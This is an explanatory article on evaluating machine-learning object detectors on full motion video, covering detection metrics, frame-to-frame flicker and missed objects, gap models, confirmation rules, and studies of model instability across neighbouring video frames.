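# Testing machine learning object recognition on full motion video: misclassified and missed objects across frames

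## What a recogniser reports on video, and how it can be wrong

An object recogniser is a machine learning model that finds objects in an image and labels them, for example as "car" or "person", usually marking where each one is. On video it repeats this many times a second. Even a model that does well on still photographs may call the same vehicle a car in one second and a truck in the next, stop reporting it for a while, or never report it.

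Full motion video (FMV) is the military and surveillance name for continuous footage at roughly television frame rates, usually from an aircraft or a fixed camera. The wider official term is motion imagery. The US Department of Defense (US DOD, 2008) set its lower limit at about one image per second in a technical profile for drone video. The Motion Imagery Standards Board, which drafts the standards for US defence and intelligence agencies and for NATO, also requires that the images follow one another in time and visibly overlap. In an FAQ passage that the vendor Datatoys reproduces in *What is the difference between Motion Imagery and Full Motion Video?*, the Board describes FMV as a narrow subset of motion imagery with location data and commercial playback rates. It also says that the term has no formal definition and should not be used in contracts.

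A frame is one still image in a video, and the frame rate is the number of frames per second. A clip is a continuous stretch of video that a tester treats as one item. The 2008 profile lists 24 to 30 frames per second for standard definition and up to 60 for some high-definition formats, so a car that stays in view for ten seconds at 30 frames per second appears in 300 frames. Wide-area aerial cameras record only two or three frames per second, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Adding Context to Full-Motion Video for Improved Surveillance and Situational Awareness*. They cover far more ground than a zoomed-in FMV camera, which gives what the article calls a "soda straw" view, so narrow that objects constantly move in and out of it.

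### From footage to report

Footage normally reaches the recogniser in compressed form. Compression saves space by storing most frames as changes from their neighbours, and a decoder rebuilds the full pictures. The 2008 profile allows ratios of up to 28:1 or 56:1 for standard definition, depending on the format, and gives 45:1 or 80:1 as typical for high definition. Compression at these ratios permanently removes some detail. *Spatial Pyramid Context-Aware Moving Object Detection and Tracking for Full Motion Video* (Poostchi, 2017) lists compression artefacts as a difficulty, along with motion blur, sensor noise, sudden changes of light and a moving camera. Targets also look small when filmed from the air.

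Resizing makes objects even smaller. Many recognisers accept images of a fixed size, so the software shrinks each frame to fit or cuts it into tiles. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 reduces a car 36 pixels long to 12 pixels.

The recogniser may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. For footage with several objects in view, the usual choice is a detector, which draws a box round each object it finds, labels it, and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines how two well-known older detectors do this. The detector first turns the pixels into visual features, then proposes regions that might hold an object. For a 640-by-480 image, Faster R-CNN proposes about 1,000 regions, and RetinaNet, which covers every position on a dense grid, proposes 163,206. For each region, one component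 adjusts the edges of the box while another scores it against every class on the detector's list and against "background". Regions with a high enough class score become detections. Finally, the detector removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where boxes of the same class overlap heavily.

An object can be lost at any of these points. There may be no region covering it, or the adjustment may move the box off it. The scoring component may classify it as background or as another class. Duplicate removal may discard a well-placed box because a badly placed one scored higher. Newer designs such as YOLO26 and RF-DETR have no separate duplicate-removal step, but they still output boxes, labels and scores.

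The system then discards any detection that scores below a confidence threshold, which somebody has to choose. Miller and colleagues used 0.3, and *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) used 0.50 on dashcam video.

So far the system has treated each frame as a separate image. A tracker then links detections across frames into tracks, each meant to follow one object. A common method uses a Kalman filter to estimate each object's position and speed, predicts where its box will be in the next frame, and matches that prediction to the new detections. When nothing matches, the tracker can continue the track on predictions alone for a few frames before dropping it. Most trackers once used only high-scoring boxes. *ByteTrack* (2021) adds a second pass that tries to match the leftover tracks to low-scoring boxes, because real objects often score low when they are partly hidden, blurred or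 changing in size.

The tracks may go straight to a person. Neumann, Knegjens and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the uncertainty of event detection in full motion video*, studied a processing chain of this kind, built to extract events from hours of airborne footage for analysts short of time. Errors from every stage can reach the analyst, so they trained a second model to estimate which detections were correct.

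A video-language model takes video frames and text as input and answers in text, for example with a description of the scene. It does not have to produce boxes or scores.

### Overlap, precision and recall

To score a detector, a tester needs ground truth, a human record of which objects are present, where, and in which frames. The detector's box rarely matches the human-drawn box exactly, so the tester measures intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Under the usual rule, set out in detail in *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a detection is correct if it has the right label and an IoU above 0.5 with an object not already matched to another detection.

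That limit is harder to meet for small objects. A detector's box for a car 12 pixels long and 6 high might be the right size but 4 pixels too far to the right. It then shares 8 × 6 = 48 pixels with the true box, and the two together cover 72 + 72 − 48 = 96, so the IoU is exactly 0.5. On a car 120 pixels long, the same 4-pixel error would barely lower the IoU.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose a frame contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes labelled "car", with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The boxes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 each fit a different car, the other two fit nothing, and the fourth car has no box. The result depends on the threshold:

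| Threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) combines the results from every threshold into one number. The tester moves the threshold through its range, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*). The standard calculation first smooths the curve so that precision never rises as recall grows. Here precision counts as 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, as 0.75 for recall between 0.50 and 0.75, and as zero beyond that, because no threshold finds the fourth car. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

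Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, while "AP@50" uses only 0.50. All these scores pool boxes from every picture without identifying which boxes belong to the same car, so video benchmarks also use scores that cover whole clips.

### Errors within one frame

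A recogniser can make four basic errors on a single frame, and Bolya and colleagues give each a numerical boundary. In a misclassification, the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object but carries the wrong label. A badly placed box has the right label but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. In a false alarm, the box has an IoU of no more than 0.1 with any real object. An omission is a visible object that matches nothing in the recogniser's output and remains after the tester has accounted for the other three errors. Their scheme has two more categories, for boxes wrong in both label and position and for second boxes on an object already found.

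Published miss rates usually include misclassified objects as well as undetected ones. If a detector calls a car a truck, the standard count records a false positive for "truck" and a false negative, or missed object, for "car". Using this count, Miller and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. Of RetinaNet's misses, 77.9% were objects that it boxed well enough but scored as background, and 9.5% were objects that it assigned to another class.

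The mix of causes behind the misses varied with the images. In images of household objects that a person turned in front of a humanoid robot, confusion between classes was the leading cause. In frames from robots searching underground tunnels, background errors made up 82.8% of the misses for one detector and 94.6% for the other. Miller and colleagues had trained the detectors for the tunnel test on the robot team's own images, so the two cases differ in training data as well as scenery. Still, testers cannot assume that a detector will fail elsewhere in the same way it fails on web photographs.

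### One car, ten seconds

Errors over time are easiest to see on a single object. Suppose a drone films at 30 frames per second. A car takes 300 frames to cross its view, and a bridge hides the car for one second of the crossing. The detector runs on every frame with a threshold of 0.5.

| Frames | Report | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | nothing | late detection, by 1.5 seconds |
| 46–90 | "car" | none |
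| 91–96 | nothing | flicker |
| 97–120 | "car" | none |
| 121–150 | nothing (car under the bridge) | none |
| 151–180 | "truck" | label switch, then 30 frames of misclassification |
| 181–200 | "car", but the box takes in the car's shadow and the IoU is 0.4 | badly placed box |
| 201–270 | "car" | none |
| 271–300 | nothing (car still in view) | loss before the object leaves |

If the detector also reported a second "car" on the roof of a shed in frames 60 to 62, that would be a false alarm. The remaining type of error is an object that the detector never reports. If the car's score peaks at 0.9, a threshold of 0.95 would make the detector miss it in every frame of the same footage.

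The car is visible in 270 frames. The detector labels and locates it correctly in 139 of them, misses it in 81, mislabels it in 30 and places it badly off position in 20. Its success rate is about half if we count frames, but 100% if we count objects, because it found the only car. The missed frames also differ in importance. A person watching the screen might not notice a gap of six frames, which lasts a fifth of a second, but a delay of a second and a half at the start could be serious for anyone relying on the system for a warning.

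Taherin and colleagues attribute flicker to partial covering, blur, and changes in light and size. Their system fills short gaps by keeping the predicted box on screen for up to two frames, which raised AP@50 to 0.617, from between 0.572 and 0.578. The dashcam clips were labelled at five frames per second, so two frames is 0.4 seconds. Accuracy fell when predictions ran for five or eight frames, because old boxes stayed where the object no longer was. Some systems save power by running the detector on alternate frames and repeating the last boxes in between. On the same clips, this lowered AP@50 by 8.6 percentage points. Taherin and colleagues think much of that loss came when an object was entering the frame, emerging from cover or changing speed.

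Trackers can also introduce errors. After the bridge, the tracker may give the car a new track number, and anyone counting tracks would then count two cars. This is separate from a label switch, since both tracks may be labelled "car". *ByteTraX* (2026) links the high rate of such renumbering in standard ByteTrack to fluctuating detection scores, so these fluctuations can make the count wrong even when every box the detector draws is correct.

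There is no agreed list of errors over time. *TIVE* (2022) reports that tools for sorting errors are well developed for still images, but that there are only a few related efforts for video. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) separates tracks that are too short from tracks with gaps, and also scores how much boxes jitter. An earlier measure of steadiness, in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016), deliberately penalises only variation, so it ignores a box that is always too large by the same amount.

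The one second the object spends under the bridge does not count as an error. An object hidden from view is an omission only if the rules of the test require the system to keep reporting it, as a test of tracking through cover might. If the tester counts those 30 frames as errors, the detector's share of correct frames falls from 51% to 46% with no change in its output. To apply either rule, the tester needs ground truth that records when something blocks the view. Du, Qi and colleagues (2018) recorded this, among other attributes, for about 80,000 frames of drone video in *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark*.

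### How the threshold turns one error into another

In frame 160, the detector labelled the car "truck". It might have scored that region 0.55 for "truck" and 0.40 for "car". With those scores, a threshold of 0.5 produces a misclassification. At 0.6, the detector reports no box, so the same uncertain classification becomes an omission. At 0.35, a detector that removes duplicates class by class keeps both boxes, so it finds the car but also reports a spurious truck in the same place.

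So a supplier can reduce the number of wrong labels by raising the threshold, without improving the detector, but more objects will then be missing from the report. Lowering the threshold accepts more low-scoring boxes, which finds more real objects but also lets in more false ones, according to *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023). Tracking reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) describes the threshold as sensitive and in need of careful tuning. It reports that, between 0.2 and 0.8, a tracker with a second pass over low-scoring boxes was more robust than SORT, an older tracker without one. A misclassification rate is therefore close to meaningless without the threshold and the omission rate from the same run.

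Video-language models often give no confidence scores, so the tester has no threshold to adjust. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) could not use the usual mAP calculation, which needs a score for every box, and sorted the errors into the TIDE categories instead. When such a model omits an object from its answer, the text alone does not show whether the model nearly mentioned the object or did not register it at all.

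## Why accuracy on single frames does not predict accuracy on a clip

Frame recall is the share of all object appearances, counted frame by frame, that a model identifies correctly. Object recall is the share of distinct objects that the model identifies at least once, or for a stated share of their time in view. Frame recall depends only on how many appearances the model misses, so it is the same whether the misses are spread across all the objects or fall on a few.

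### Two detectors with 95% frame recall

Suppose a test contains 100 objects, each visible for 300 frames, or ten seconds at 30 frames per second. Detector A has a 5% chance of missing each object in each frame, independently of every other frame. Detector B misses the same five objects in every frame and never misses the other 95. Each detector misses about 1,500 of the 30,000 object appearances, so each has a frame recall of about 95%.

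Detector A finds every object in at least one frame. The chance that it misses a given object in all 300 frames is 0.05^300, or about 1 in 10^390. But almost every object's record has gaps, because the chance of detecting a given object in all 300 frames is 0.95^300, about 2 in 10 million. A typical object has 14 gaps, most of them one frame long. Detector B detects the same 95 objects in every frame and never detects the other five.

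Later software can fairly easily fill gaps as short as Detector A's. Detector B's omissions are harder to handle because nothing in its output indicates that five objects are missing.

*VmAP* (Sobti, Mavi and colleagues, 2021) describes two pedestrians who walk in front of a mobile robot for ten frames. One detector finds each pedestrian in five random frames, and another finds one pedestrian in all ten frames and the other in none. Both detectors get the same score, but the second might let the robot hit the pedestrian it missed. The paper also simulates detectors on ImageNet VID, a benchmark of short clips. The simulations kept the total number of detections about the same while moving more and more of the misses onto objects that were small, dark, low in contrast or fast-moving. The mean average precision (mAP) hardly changed. This demonstrates a weakness of mAP, but it doesn't show that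 any real detector is biased, because the simulated detections were drawn from the ground truth.

mAP also doesn't measure when the misses occur. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) notes that a detector that finds an object only in the second half of the frames where it appears gets the same mAP as one that finds it in alternate frames.

Steadiness scores have the opposite problem. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* defines "fragment error" as the number of times an object changes from detected to missed or back, divided by the number of steps between frames. Lower is better. Detector A scores about 0.095, and Detector B scores zero because it never switches between detecting and missing an object.

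### Between the two: a model with gaps

Real detectors fall somewhere between A and B. A simple model for them is a two-state Markov chain, in which each visible object is either seen or missed, with a fixed chance of switching from each state at each new frame. Let *a* be the chance that the detector loses a seen object in the next frame, and *b* the chance that it recovers a missed one. Gaps then last 1/*b* frames on average, and the long-run share of missed frames is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

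If we hold the missed share at 5%, only the mean gap length is left to vary. For a mean gap of half a second, *b* is 1/15 and *a* is about 1/285. The results for 100 objects in view for 300 frames are:

| Mean gap | Objects with an unbroken record | Objects never reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 frames (Detector A) | 0.00002 | practically 0 |
| 3 frames (0.1 seconds) | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 15 frames (0.5 seconds) | 33 | practically 0 |
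| 150 frames (5 seconds) | 86 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited (Detector B) | 95 | 5 |

Every row has a frame recall of 95%. The calculation assumes that all objects share the same *a* and *b*, and that 5% of them are in the missed state when they first appear. The 5% figure is optimistic because objects often enter the picture small or partly cut off.

Gap length can decide whether a system is safe. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and another five lead to a crash. The chance that Detector A misses the vehicle in any given 14 consecutive frames is less than one in a billion billion. When the mean gap is 15 frames, 41% of gaps last at least 14 frames. *The missing link* (2021) requires safety arguments for automated driving to include an explicit "linking expression"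 that relates errors on single frames to hazardous sequences of errors. Raising the miss rate of 0.05 to the 14th power is one such expression, but it is valid only if the misses are independent.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, put the two-state model into a driving simulator. They gave the driving software Apollo the true position of a vehicle ahead but withheld it for random stretches. Collisions became rarer as the share of detected frames rose to about 75%, but no rarer beyond that. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low share of detected frames if the gaps were short. In another scenario, however, short interruptions did cause a failure. The software received a crossing pedestrian's position in every frame but kept losing the track. As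 the chance of losing it approached 50%, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

Misses are likely to cluster in time. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) argues that detections at nearby times are highly correlated because they depend on features of the object and its surroundings that change slowly. In its example, a laser-based detector lost a distant black car for three time steps and then found it again. Before the loss, the tracker could assign a 99.9% probability to the car's existence. If misses were independent, with a 5% chance each, three in a row would cut that probability to 11%. Under the paper's model of persistent misses, it falls only to 87.5%, so the tracker is more likely to link the next detection to the same car.

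In the two-state model, a gap is equally likely to end in the next frame however long it has already lasted. In practice, a long gap is less likely to end, because it is a sign that the object is hard to detect. Mao and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured the detection delays of R-FCN, an older detector, on 120 ImageNet VID clips. If the detector had the same chance *p* of finding every object in every frame, the mean delay would be 1/*p* − 1 frames and very long delays would be rare. Most delays roughly fitted this pattern, but there were many more very long ones than expected, which Mao and colleagues attribute to "hard instances".

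One way to address this is to estimate separate switching probabilities for different conditions. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) did this in *PEM* for 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, grouping objects by direction, distance and how much of each was visible. The scenes had ground truth only twice a second, so a model fitted to them cannot represent flicker shorter than half a second.

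The tester estimates the mean gap by dividing the number of missed frames by the number of gaps. The car in the earlier ten-second example had gaps of 45, 6 and 30 frames, which gives a mean of 27 frames. This is probably too low, because the last gap ended only because the car left the view. A usable estimate also needs far more than one object.

### Reporting after three hits in five frames

Many systems wait for several detections before they report anything. Under a "3-of-5" rule, the system reports an object only if the detector found it in at least three of the last five frames, counting the current one. For Detector A, the chances of five, four and three hits are:

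- 0.95^5 = 0.774
- 5 × 0.95^4 × 0.05 = 0.204
- 10 × 0.95^3 × 0.05^2 = 0.021

Together they come to 0.999, so recall rises from 95% to about 99.9%.

False alarms fall even more. Suppose the detector draws a false box at a particular spot in 2% of frames, again independently. The chance of three or more false boxes in five frames is about 0.008%. At 30 frames per second, requiring three detections in five frames would cut false alarms at that spot from 36 a minute to about one every seven minutes.

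The drawback is that an object must be in view for at least three frames, a tenth of a second, before the system can report it. The 99.9% figure applies only from the fifth frame onward. Over all 300 frames, recall is about 99.2%, because the system reports nothing in the first two. The system may also keep reporting an object for two frames after the object has left the view.

For Detector B, the rule recovers nothing, because the five objects it misses have no hits and so never reach three hits. For detectors in between, the benefit shrinks quickly as gaps get longer. The rule raises recall from 95% to 96.2% when the mean gap is three frames, but only to 95.1% when the mean gap is 15 frames.

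So a detector with lower frame recall can perform better on video. If a third detector missed each frame independently with 20% probability, the 3-of-5 rule would raise its recall from 80% to 94.2%, and it would find all 100 objects, while detector B would still miss five.

The false alarm calculation also assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame. The false car on the shed roof in the earlier example appeared in three frames in a row, so the rule would confirm it. Motro and Ghosh expect most false alarms in driving to come from stationary features seen from a particular angle, which would make them persistent too. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire detector that reacts to clouds, steam and grey surfaces. A cloud can easily stay in view for longer than a five-frame window, and the detector checks colour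 and size as well as requiring detections to persist over several frames.

Designers can choose different numbers of hits and frames. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025), a study of ship detection by satellite radar, reports that a system requiring one hit in ten frames reaches 99% detection even if the chance of a hit in each frame is 36.9%. But this rule also multiplies false alarms. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses 10 of 15 frames on driving video at 30 frames per second, because 15 frames correspond to a reaction time of half a second.

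A badly chosen rule can make flicker worse. If a tracker drops an object at the first miss and needs three consecutive hits to report it again, each isolated miss removes the object from three frames of output, and Detector A's recall falls from 95% to 86%. Partly to avoid this problem, Taherin and colleagues fill gaps only for objects whose last real detection scored at least 0.5.

### Why almost identical frames get different results

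Some flicker comes from the confidence threshold. If a car's score follows a bell curve across frames, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it drops below a threshold of 0.5 in 16% of frames. A car that averages 0.8 with the same variation almost never does. *COVTrack++* (2026) shows objects flickering in this way even though consecutive frames look nearly the same. Labels can also switch when two classes have similar scores. If "car" averages 0.46 and "truck" 0.44, a small change in either score can reverse their order.

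Motion blur, a partly hidden object or a cluttered background can make a detector's score drop suddenly for a single frame. In *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) found such one-frame drops in a few percent of about 8,000 frames from 73 short videos of varied scenes. Some 60 to 70% of the drops had a visible cause such as these. Their definition includes some drops to between 0.5 and 0.6, where a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the object.

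Another 20 to 30% of the drops came from the design of the detectors. Both detectors start from anchor boxes, a fixed set of boxes of various sizes, shapes and positions, and adjust the nearest one to fit the object. As an object moves or grows, the best anchor changes from one box to its neighbour, and around that point both can score too low. Training had labelled an anchor with an overlap of 0.501 as a match and one with 0.499 as a non-match. Hosoya and colleagues replaced this sharp limit with a gradual one, which removed most of these drops without lowering overall accuracy.

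A more general cause is that many image models can change their answer when an image changes very slightly. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) tested several convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns, on 1,000 photographs before and after a one-pixel change. In some tests, the top label changed for nearly 30% of the photographs, though a person could not see the difference.

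If the image moves one pixel to the right, so does the map of filter responses, so the filters alone should not make the result depend on where an object is. Downsampling introduces that dependence, because the network keeps only every second value of the map to save computation. If a filter responds strongly at a single point, the network may keep that response when the point falls on an even pixel and discard it when the point falls on an odd one. Networks repeat this step several times. In one of those tested, the total reduction was a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the result unchanged.

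Signal engineers call this effect aliasing, and their standard remedy is to blur a signal before discarding values. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) added such blurring to networks and made their output more consistent. Azulay and Weiss found that it helped only partly, since a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time in one of their harder tests. They explain why using a single spike, which becomes (0, 4, 4, 0) after blurring and downsampling. The same spike shifted by one pixel becomes (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so the total is preserved. But networks also contain steps that suppress low values. If the next step passes only values above 5, it removes the first signal entirely but keeps the 6 in the second.

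Training on shifted images did not solve the problem either, because the networks became stable mainly for pictures like those they had trained on, where photographers tend to put a large object in the centre. They were much more sensitive to shifts when a photograph was shrunk and placed on a black background. Objects in aerial footage are also often small and off-centre, so networks may be more sensitive to shifts there too, although Azulay and Weiss did not test aerial footage.

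*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) disputes an earlier study's conclusion that more modern networks are less stable under shifts. When Gu and colleagues trained models on frames from web video and shifted the images without shrinking them, the more accurate models were more stable. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's black backgrounds, which were absent from the networks' training data. The two studies agree that small shifts can change the output, and Gu and colleagues also measured drops in accuracy between neighbouring frames of real video.

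Detectors are also sensitive to shifts. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed COCO photographs on a black background and moved them by at most one pixel. They compared the best and worst positions for each photograph, and the gap in AP@50 was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. The label on one animal changed from elephant to cow. Blurring before downsampling narrowed the gap by about 30%. These gaps are between extremes, so the usual change from one frame to the next would be smaller.

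Later networks do better, but the problem remains. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) redesigned the other processing steps as well as the downsampling. Its network gives identical results when an image shifts and the pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. When a real camera turns, however, new scenery enters the picture. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested realistic shifts and found that a random one-pixel shift changed this network's label for about 1% of photographs. DINOv2, a large model trained on a huge image collection, changed its label for 2.4%. Even with the worst one-pixel shift for each photograph, DINOv2 kept its label on 93% of them. The instability is concentrated in a minority of images, which is another reason not to apply one error rate to every object.

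### Why other errors last

An object's alignment with the pixel grid can change with every frame, so errors from this cause tend to be brief. Other causes persist while the object is in view. A car filmed from high altitude remains a few pixels long until the aircraft descends or the camera zooms in. If the detector was trained mostly on street-level photographs, a view from directly above differs from its training data in every frame. A grey vehicle on grey asphalt has poor contrast throughout.

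*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by hand and found that small and partly hidden people were a major problem. In a video example from Sobti and colleagues, the higher-scoring of two detectors (mAP 78.0 versus 75.1) missed a small boat in one clip.

The most extreme case is a class the detector has not learned. Hosoya and colleagues could use only 73 of their 90 videos because the other 17 contained none of the 20 classes their detectors had learned. The detectors could not have labelled any object correctly in any frame of those 17 videos.

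Lasting causes also make detections flicker. A small or faint object may score close to the threshold for the whole clip, so slight changes in the image move its score above or below it. The detector might find the object in half of the frames, and the 3-of-5 rule would help only if those hits were spread evenly enough across the clip.

A faster camera does not solve this, because doubling the frame rate would give the detector twice as many separate chances to find each object only if misses were independent. A car that is too small to detect at 30 frames per second is just as small at 60, and a half-second gap in detection grows from 15 missed frames to 30. At 60 frames per second, the 3-of-5 rule would also cover only a twelfth of a second, so the hits it counts would be less independent than at 30.

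## Experiments on neighbouring frames of real video

Several experiments have measured how often a model that recognises an object in one frame gets it wrong a fraction of a second later, when the picture has barely changed. The experiments used web video and street scenes rather than aerial footage, and nearly all the models date from 2021 or earlier.

### An average neighbour

Gu and colleagues used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of about 380,000 web video segments, each 15 to 20 seconds long and showing objects in natural settings. They drew 56,209 frames at random, each from a different continuous shot of a single object, and called these anchor frames. They then took the five neighbouring frames before each anchor and the five after it, at 15 frames per second, so the farthest neighbours were a third of a second away.

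They then trained 12 convolutional architectures to sort the anchor frames into 23 classes, without using the neighbouring frames in training. They trained each architecture twice, once from scratch and once from a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 24 resulting models correctly labelled between 72.5% and 88.7% of the test anchors.

Comparing accuracy on anchors with accuracy on neighbours would have shown nothing, because a neighbour is on average exactly as hard as an anchor. A classifier could get 85% of both right and still fail on different objects each time. So Gu and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right on the anchor, and measured how often it was also right on the neighbour:

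R = P( f(neighbour) = y | f(anchor) = y )

Here f gives the model's label for a frame and y is the true label. R fell as the time between the two frames grew, and more accurate models had a higher R. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) reports a loss of about 3% for the best of these models on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

Gu and colleagues also altered the anchor frames artificially in ten ways and checked whether the models that were most robust to each alteration were also the most robust to real neighbouring frames. The correlation was 0.97 for small sideways shifts, which fits the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts described earlier. It was nearly as high for changes in saturation (0.96), hue (0.95) and brightness (0.93), but much lower for blur (0.50), JPEG compression (0.40) and pixelation (−0.10). A tester with no suitable video could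 therefore use small shifts to rank models, but a compression test would probably not give the same ranking. The correlations are based on only 24 models, which also differed in overall accuracy, so they don't establish that shifts cause the errors on video.

Another comparison was with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to cause an error. Researchers commonly limit the change in any pixel value to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The largest change in any pixel value between video frames 66 milliseconds apart averaged 213. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the frame pairs where the model was right on the first frame and wrong on the second stayed within the limit. A model that resists every adversarial change within that limit could therefore still fail on almost all of these pairs.

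Gu and colleagues tried six training techniques as remedies, with 25 settings for each. None helped all 12 architectures, and the largest gain they reported for any single architecture was 1.3%.

### The worst of twenty neighbours

Nobody had checked by eye that the neighbouring frames in this experiment looked alike. If the camera swung round or the object moved quickly, the next frame might have looked quite different, and an error there would be easier to excuse. Shankar and colleagues set out to remove such cases.

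The test sets ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust were built from anchor frames in ImageNet VID and YouTube-BoundingBoxes, with up to ten frames on either side of each anchor, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers compared 71,660 pairs of frames. They rejected a pair if the motion, background or blur changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time because people watching a sequence often fail to notice large changes. After the review, 3,139 anchor frames and 57,897 images remained, with 1,109 of the anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,030 in YTBB-Robust. The typical anchor had 20 approved neighbours.

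A model passes an anchor only if it labels every approved neighbour correctly. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting score pm-k, for "plus or minus k frames":

accuracy (pm-k) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ max L( f(b), yᵢ )

The sum runs over the N anchors. For each anchor, the maximum runs over its approved neighbours b within k frames, and yᵢ is the true label. L is 0 if the model's label is right and 1 if it is wrong, so one misclassified neighbour makes the maximum 1 and the model fails that anchor. In all the results here, k is 10.

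The table gives the scores of three ordinary classifiers on both test sets. ResNet is a widely used family of convolutional networks, and the number in each name is how many layers the network has. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the model further, here on frames from the same video collection.

| Model | Test set | Anchor frame | Worst neighbour | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs only | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
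| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs only | YTBB-Robust | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | YTBB-Robust | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | YTBB-Robust | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-152 classified about 940 of the 1,109 anchor frames correctly, but for only about 780 of them did it also classify all the neighbouring frames correctly. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on video made it much more accurate on this dataset but did not change the drop in accuracy when neighbouring frames were included.

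Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust across all 45 classifiers. Their per-model scores give medians of about 17 and 15, so the reported 10 looks too low. It is close to the drop for the fine-tuned ResNets, which did better than most.

### Why the losses differ so much

Gu and colleagues found a loss of 3%, while Shankar and colleagues found a drop of 16 points for the same kind of model. Most of the difference comes from the scoring. The first figure is based on the chance of an error on one neighbouring frame at a given distance, and the second on the chance of at least one error among about twenty neighbouring frames.

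Suppose a model labels ten anchors correctly, each with 20 neighbours, but gets 20 of the 200 neighbours wrong. Its average accuracy over all neighbours is 90% regardless of how the errors are distributed. Its pm-10 score is also 90% if all 20 errors belong to one anchor, but zero if each anchor has two.

The results also depend on the footage. Gu and colleagues used only YouTube-BoundingBoxes, so the fairest comparison is with YTBB-Robust. On that dataset, ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 84.7%, so roughly 9% of the anchor frames it got right had a neighbour it got wrong. That leaves the difference between 3% and 9% to explain.

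If each of 20 neighbours had an independent 3% chance of error, 46% of the groups would contain at least one error. At 2%, the figure would be 33%. The observed figure was only 9%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of clips. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and selected frames differently, but real classifiers' errors are clearly far from independent, unlike those of Detector A in the earlier example.

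Human review reduced ResNet-152's drop from 16.2 to 14.6 points on the ImageNet VID frames and from 10.0 to 8.2 on the YouTube ones, so it cannot explain why Shankar and colleagues found a larger loss. Most of the loss remained even when people agreed that the frames looked alike. The reviewers also found that 41% of the accepted YouTube anchors lacked a label for something in the picture. If these labels had not been added, a classifier that correctly named an unlabelled object would have been marked wrong.

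Shankar and colleagues checked some other explanations:

- **Frame rate.** The drop was 14.0 points for videos at 25 frames per second, 12.8 at 29 and 16.6 at 30.
- **Difficult classes.** Lions and monkeys were particularly hard, but the drop was spread over most classes, with a median of 14.0 points per class on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.
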